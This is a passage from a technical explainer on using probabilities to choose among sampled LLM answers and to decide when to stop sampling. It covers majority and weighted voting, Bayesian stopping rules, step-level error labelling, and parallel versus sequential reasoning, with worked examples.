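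Wrong likelihoods can do similar damage. If the model treats bats as flightless, BED-LLM will reject the bat every time the model proposes it. A full posterior would keep the bat at a low probability, which later answers could raise. But extra evidence makes the posterior worse if the error affects every update, as when a system counts three copies of the same check as independent.

A poor prior is easier to overcome if it gives the truth some probability and the likelihoods are sound, but it can still matter a great deal when there is little evidence. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people, the untrained models did well from the first round, probably because many people do want cheaper flights. The Bayesian Assistant did not start with that expectation, and it wrongly assumed that people always choose according to their preferences. The models that had learned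 by imitating the Assistant made better recommendations than it did.

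## Using probabilities to choose an answer and to stop checking

A system that samples several answers to one question has to decide which to return and when to stop sampling. Probabilities can guide both decisions, but it is easy to confuse the probability that an answer is the model's most common one with the probability that it is right.

### From several samples to one answer

*Majority voting* returns the answer that appears most often. If the samples gave the answers a₁ to aₙ, the score of a candidate answer a is

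V(a) = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

*Weighted voting* counts some votes more than others. The weight wᵢ can be a verifier's score for sample i:

W(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × 1[aᵢ = a]

A *posterior over answers* applies Bayes' rule to each candidate. If the samples and the verifier's errors are independent,

P(a | data) ∝ π(a) × Π (r × Lᵢ)

with the product taken over the samples that gave the answer a. Here π(a) is the prior probability of a, and r is how much more often the model gives an answer when it is right than when it is wrong. Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio of the verifier's score. Dividing each result by the total over all candidates turns it into a probability.

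Suppose a model answers the date problem six times. Three answers are 18, which ignores the leap day. Two are 20, which includes the leap day but also counts 20 February itself. One is 19, the right answer. To calculate the posterior, suppose the three candidates start out equally likely and the model gives the right answer half the time and each wrong one a quarter of the time, so r is 2. Suppose also that a verifier's score of s has a likelihood ratio of s / (1 − s), as it would if the verifier were calibrated on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

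| Answer | Verifier's scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | **3** | 0.90 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.60, 0.60 | 2 | **1.20** | 19% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | **80%** |

Each method picks a different answer. The posterior picks the answer 19 because a score of 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 19, while two scores of 0.60 have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The posterior is therefore very sensitive to that one score. If the verifier is overconfident and gives 0.95 to right answers only three times as often as to wrong ones, the probability of 19 drops to 38% and the posterior also picks 20.

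In practice, weighting the answers often adds little. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, weighted each answer by 1/H, where H is the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, so that confident answers counted for more. With six independent samples per question, this beat majority voting in all six comparisons, but by only one to three questions each time.

Asking a model to choose the best of its own solutions can be less accurate than taking the most common answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had small Qwen2.5 models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and pick the best. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to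 chance.

No selection rule can return an answer that isn't among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems, with 16 samples per problem. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared somewhere in the samples in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, a perfect selector could therefore have found the right answer only 43% of the time.

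Ma and Zhang also collected eight more answers to each problem and overrode the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the same model simply reasoned again, this rarely changed the vote. When the model wrote programs and the system ran them, requiring six matching results corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong, while requiring only five corrected 2.8 but made 0.7 wrong. A stronger model could also correct a weaker model's vote, but whenever the weakest model supplied the original vote, voting on the stronger model's eight answers alone scored higher than combining the two.

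### Stopping when the leader is clear

For many questions, sampling can stop early. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay in the lead, and stops if it is. In mathematics tests on models that are now old, it used an average of 13.8 samples instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%.

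The method compares only the two most common answers. Let θ be the share of the leading answer between those two if sampling continued forever. A uniform prior treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After v₁ samples for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂, which is a Beta distribution. The probability that the leader is really ahead is the part of this distribution above one half. If all the samples agree, it is

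P(θ > ½) = 1 − (½)^(v₁ + 1)

Three agreeing samples give 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%, and four give 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%. A rule with a 95% threshold therefore stops at four. If one of the first four samples disagrees, the rule stops after seven samples at the earliest, because five against one gives 93.75% and six against one gives 96.5%.

These figures are the probability that an answer is the model's majority answer, not that it is right. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital passes the 95% threshold after four samples.

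Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, tested three models on CommonsenseQA using simulated samples drawn from recorded answers. With a 99% threshold, Adaptive-Consistency found each model's most common answer essentially every time, but that answer was right on only 86% to 90% of questions. To estimate the chance that an answer is right, a system also needs to know how often answers with a similar level of agreement among samples were right on similar past questions.

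### Better priors and repeated looks

Using the uniform prior can also lead to the wrong answer being chosen as the most common. Huang and colleagues simulated a model with eight possible answers, where the most common had a probability of 50% and the next 20%. The formula above gives 75% after one sample, so a rule with a 70% threshold stopped there and found the most common answer only 50.4% of the time. With a 95% threshold, the rule took more samples than necessary, averaging 24.6 and finding the most common answer 99.5% of the time.

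Their alternative uses a prior about the shape of the distribution. Past questions may show, for example, that a model usually gives one answer about 80% of the time, but not which answer that will be on a new question. If there are only two possible answers, each sample for the leader then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94.1%, and a lead of three gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, each sample has a ratio of 1.5, and the leader must be eight ahead to pass 95%.

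With more possible answers, the program has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the known frequencies, and the number of ways grows very fast. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the frequencies are known and the threshold is close to 100%, it is enough to track the two leading answers and group the rest. The expected number of samples is then approximately

ln(1/δ) / ((p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂))

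where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers and 1 − δ is the threshold. For the simulated model, with a 95% threshold, this gives about 11 samples, and the exact rule used 12.1. If the top two answers had probabilities of 35% and 30%, it would give about 390. Near-ties are expensive to settle, and settling them may not be worth the cost, since the model hardly prefers one answer to the other.

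A prior learned from other questions can make the rule stop very early. On CommonsenseQA with a 95% threshold, it stopped after one sample for two of the three models, while Adaptive-Consistency used about five. Accuracy fell by less than one point. The guarantee still held on average, because these models gave their most common answer more than 95% of the time. But one sample can't show that a model is unsure about a particular question. Huang and colleagues say the effect of a biased prior is still an open question.

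Checking the count after every sample creates another risk, which *ConSol* (2025) describes as data peeking. Each check is another chance to stop while a less common answer is ahead by luck. Suppose a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%. The rule stops on the less common answer after four samples if all four give it, which has a probability of 0.45⁴, or 4.1%. The probability of stopping on that answer after seven samples is 1.8%. The total is already 5.9%, above the 5% that a user might expect from a 95% threshold, and later samples add to it. The Bayesian 95% is an average over the prior, so the error rate can exceed 5% when two answers are nearly tied. Newer methods offer guarantees that hold however often the system checks the count. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one method for certifying that an answer has an absolute majority and another for certifying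 that it is the single most common answer.

Other stopping rules use more than the counts. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the model's confidence in each response. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a rule that divides one sampling budget among many questions, with more samples for the uncertain ones. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), the system alternates between written reasoning and programs, and can stop when the two agree. This is probably better evidence than agreement between two pieces of written reasoning, because a slip in arithmetic is unlikely to recur in a program, though a misreading of the question could still affect both.

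### Which steps are true?

The same ideas apply within a single chain of reasoning. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) treat the truth of each step as a hidden variable. Their method, Veracity Search, looks for the true-or-false labels that best explain the correct answer, which it has to know in advance. If x is the question, z the written steps, v a set of labels and y\* the correct answer, then

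P(v | x, z, y\*) ∝ P(v | x, z) × P(y\* | x, z, v)

The first factor is the prior probability that the language model gives to the labels. The second is the probability it gives to the correct answer after seeing the labels.

Suppose a solution to the date problem includes the step "February 2024 had 28 days", and the model assigns a 10% probability to this step being false. Suppose it also assigns the answer 19 a probability of 60% when the step is marked false and 2% when it is marked true. The likelihood ratio is then 30, so learning that the answer is 19 raises the probability that the step is false from 10% to 77%.

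A chain with N steps has 2ᴺ possible sets of labels, too many to try one by one when the chain is long. Veracity Search therefore works as follows:

1. It labels the steps in order, choosing the more probable label for each.
2. It picks a step at random and considers switching its label.
3. If the switch makes the product above larger, it accepts the switch. If not, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, so that it can escape from a poor set of labels.
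4. It returns to step 2, for 200 rounds in the main tests.

With Veracity Search, four small Qwen and Llama models labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly on logic problems with planted errors. Simply asking a model to label the steps gave 69% at best, even though the model was also given the correct answer. On school mathematics, Veracity Search reached only 61% to 75%. One reason may be that marking a calculation as wrong doesn't supply the right number, which the model may need to judge later steps.

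A user who already knows the answer has little need for such a check, so Kim and colleagues used the labels to train a second version that doesn't see the answer. After training on logic problems, Qwen3 8B correctly labelled about 96% of the steps in new ones. Reversing the statements it marked as false raised accuracy on the longest problems from 52% to 81%. This repair suits logic problems because the opposite of a false statement is true. They report smaller gains from using the labels as feedback in Self-Refine, and most of their tests used planted errors.

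### Perturbing and reweighting reasoning paths

*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes guided stochastic exploration, a method that works on the Tiny Recursive Model rather than on a language model. The Tiny Recursive Model is a small neural network trained to solve one type of puzzle. Networks of this kind can have as few as 7 million parameters. The model passes an internal state, a large array of numbers, through the same network repeatedly and produces an answer from the result, without writing out its reasoning.

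Corbett and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and ran 16 copies of it on each puzzle:

1. All copies start from the same state with equal weight.
2. During each pass, the program adds a little random noise to each copy's state, so the copies follow different paths.
3. A part of the network that was trained to decide when to stop estimates the probability q that each path's current answer is right. The program multiplies the path's weight by q^β, where β controls how much the estimate counts.
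4. When a few paths hold most of the weight, the program duplicates them and drops the weakest.
5. After 48 passes, it returns the answer of the path with the highest weight.

Suppose β is 0.25 and two paths keep receiving estimates of 0.9 and 0.1. Each pass multiplies the odds between them by 9^0.25, or about 1.73, so after eight passes the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first path. This update has the same form as Bayes' rule, but successive estimates for one path are not independent evidence. The weights can therefore rank the paths well while exaggerating the difference between them.

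On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, the guided method raised the share of puzzles solved exactly from 85.9% to 98.0%. Most of the gain came from trying several paths, since an unweighted vote among 16 noisy paths scored 96.8%. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in another recursive model, where running 20 paths instead of one raised the score from 86.6% to 96.1%. The guide mattered more on a second collection of puzzles, where the original model scored 62.5%, the vote 67.7% and the guided method 77.9%. Running 16 paths needs 16 times as many network calls, but running them together on one chip took only about four times as long.

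The method didn't help with mazes. At least one of the 16 paths was right on 91.3% of the mazes, but the guided method solved only 85.6%, slightly fewer than the original model's 86.6%. The guide gave right and wrong paths almost the same scores, so it was uninformative rather than actively misleading. Corbett and colleagues could detect this without knowing the solutions, using the inequality

change in the total weight of right paths ≤ (β / 2) × spread of the guide's scores

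where the spread is the standard deviation of ln q across the paths. On the mazes it was at most 0.04, so with β at 0.25 a round of reweighting could shift at most 0.5% of the weight. The test can rule out a useful gain, but it can't certify a guide. A guide that confidently prefers wrong paths would also have a large spread.

### Independent attempts or repeated revision

A system with a fixed amount of computation can sample independent answers and take a vote, or it can revise a single answer. In most tests without outside feedback, voting is more accurate. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared equal numbers of independent and sequential solutions by Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and found that the independent ones did better in mathematics and programming.

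Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The best explanation was that models explored less when they could see their earlier answers. They reasoned more briefly and produced solutions that were more alike, sometimes word for word. The vote wasn't the main cause, because the gap remained when the researchers also took a vote among the successive revisions. The longer prompt wasn't the main cause either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

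The revisions were shorter, so equal numbers of solutions did not mean equal numbers of tokens. Mirzaei counted every token that seven methods generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. The vote did better in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind the vote. The original Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, because that model marked every answer as correct. The models tested are small and old, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to the gaps for current models.

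Sharma and Chopra found the opposite. In 43 of 45 comparisons, sequential reasoning beat independent attempts with the same token budget. The largest gap was on a competition test, where Qwen3 235B scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six independent attempts. But they limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard competition problem. Many independent attempts probably reached that limit before finishing, while the sequential version could continue from its earlier work. Their result may therefore be due more to longer reasoning than to revision.

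Other work supports this reading. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems on which one long chain of reasoning works as well as exponentially many short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that splitting a budget among several attempts helps only when each attempt has enough computation to make progress, and that newer models tend to gain less from extra attempts. That study counts a set of attempts as successful if any one is right, so a system that has to choose among them would gain even less.

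Sequential attempts also look better when the model receives reliable feedback. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts by a small Qwen model with pairs in which the second attempt follows a verifier's verdict on the first. For large response budgets, independent attempts needed about 1.7 times as many responses as the pairs to reach the same success rate, but they were slightly better for very small budgets. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to guide revision, and matches or exceeds majority voting with an average of 1.4 to 4.8 rounds. But it is compared with a vote that always uses the full number of samples, so some of the reduction in sampling may come from stopping early, which a vote can also do.

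The two approaches can be combined. Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that debate beat majority voting by 1.3 points when both used the same amount of compute. A method in which models merge several answers into a new one beat majority voting by 2.7 points. This method was most efficient when the models generated more answers in parallel than they merged in sequence.

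Voting should also give steadier answers from one run to the next. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote among 15 samples returns the first answer 79% of the time. Revision can look steadier within a run, because each answer resembles the last, but another run may start from a different answer and stay with that one. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers to a competition problem, with almost the same working each time, although the right answer was 735.
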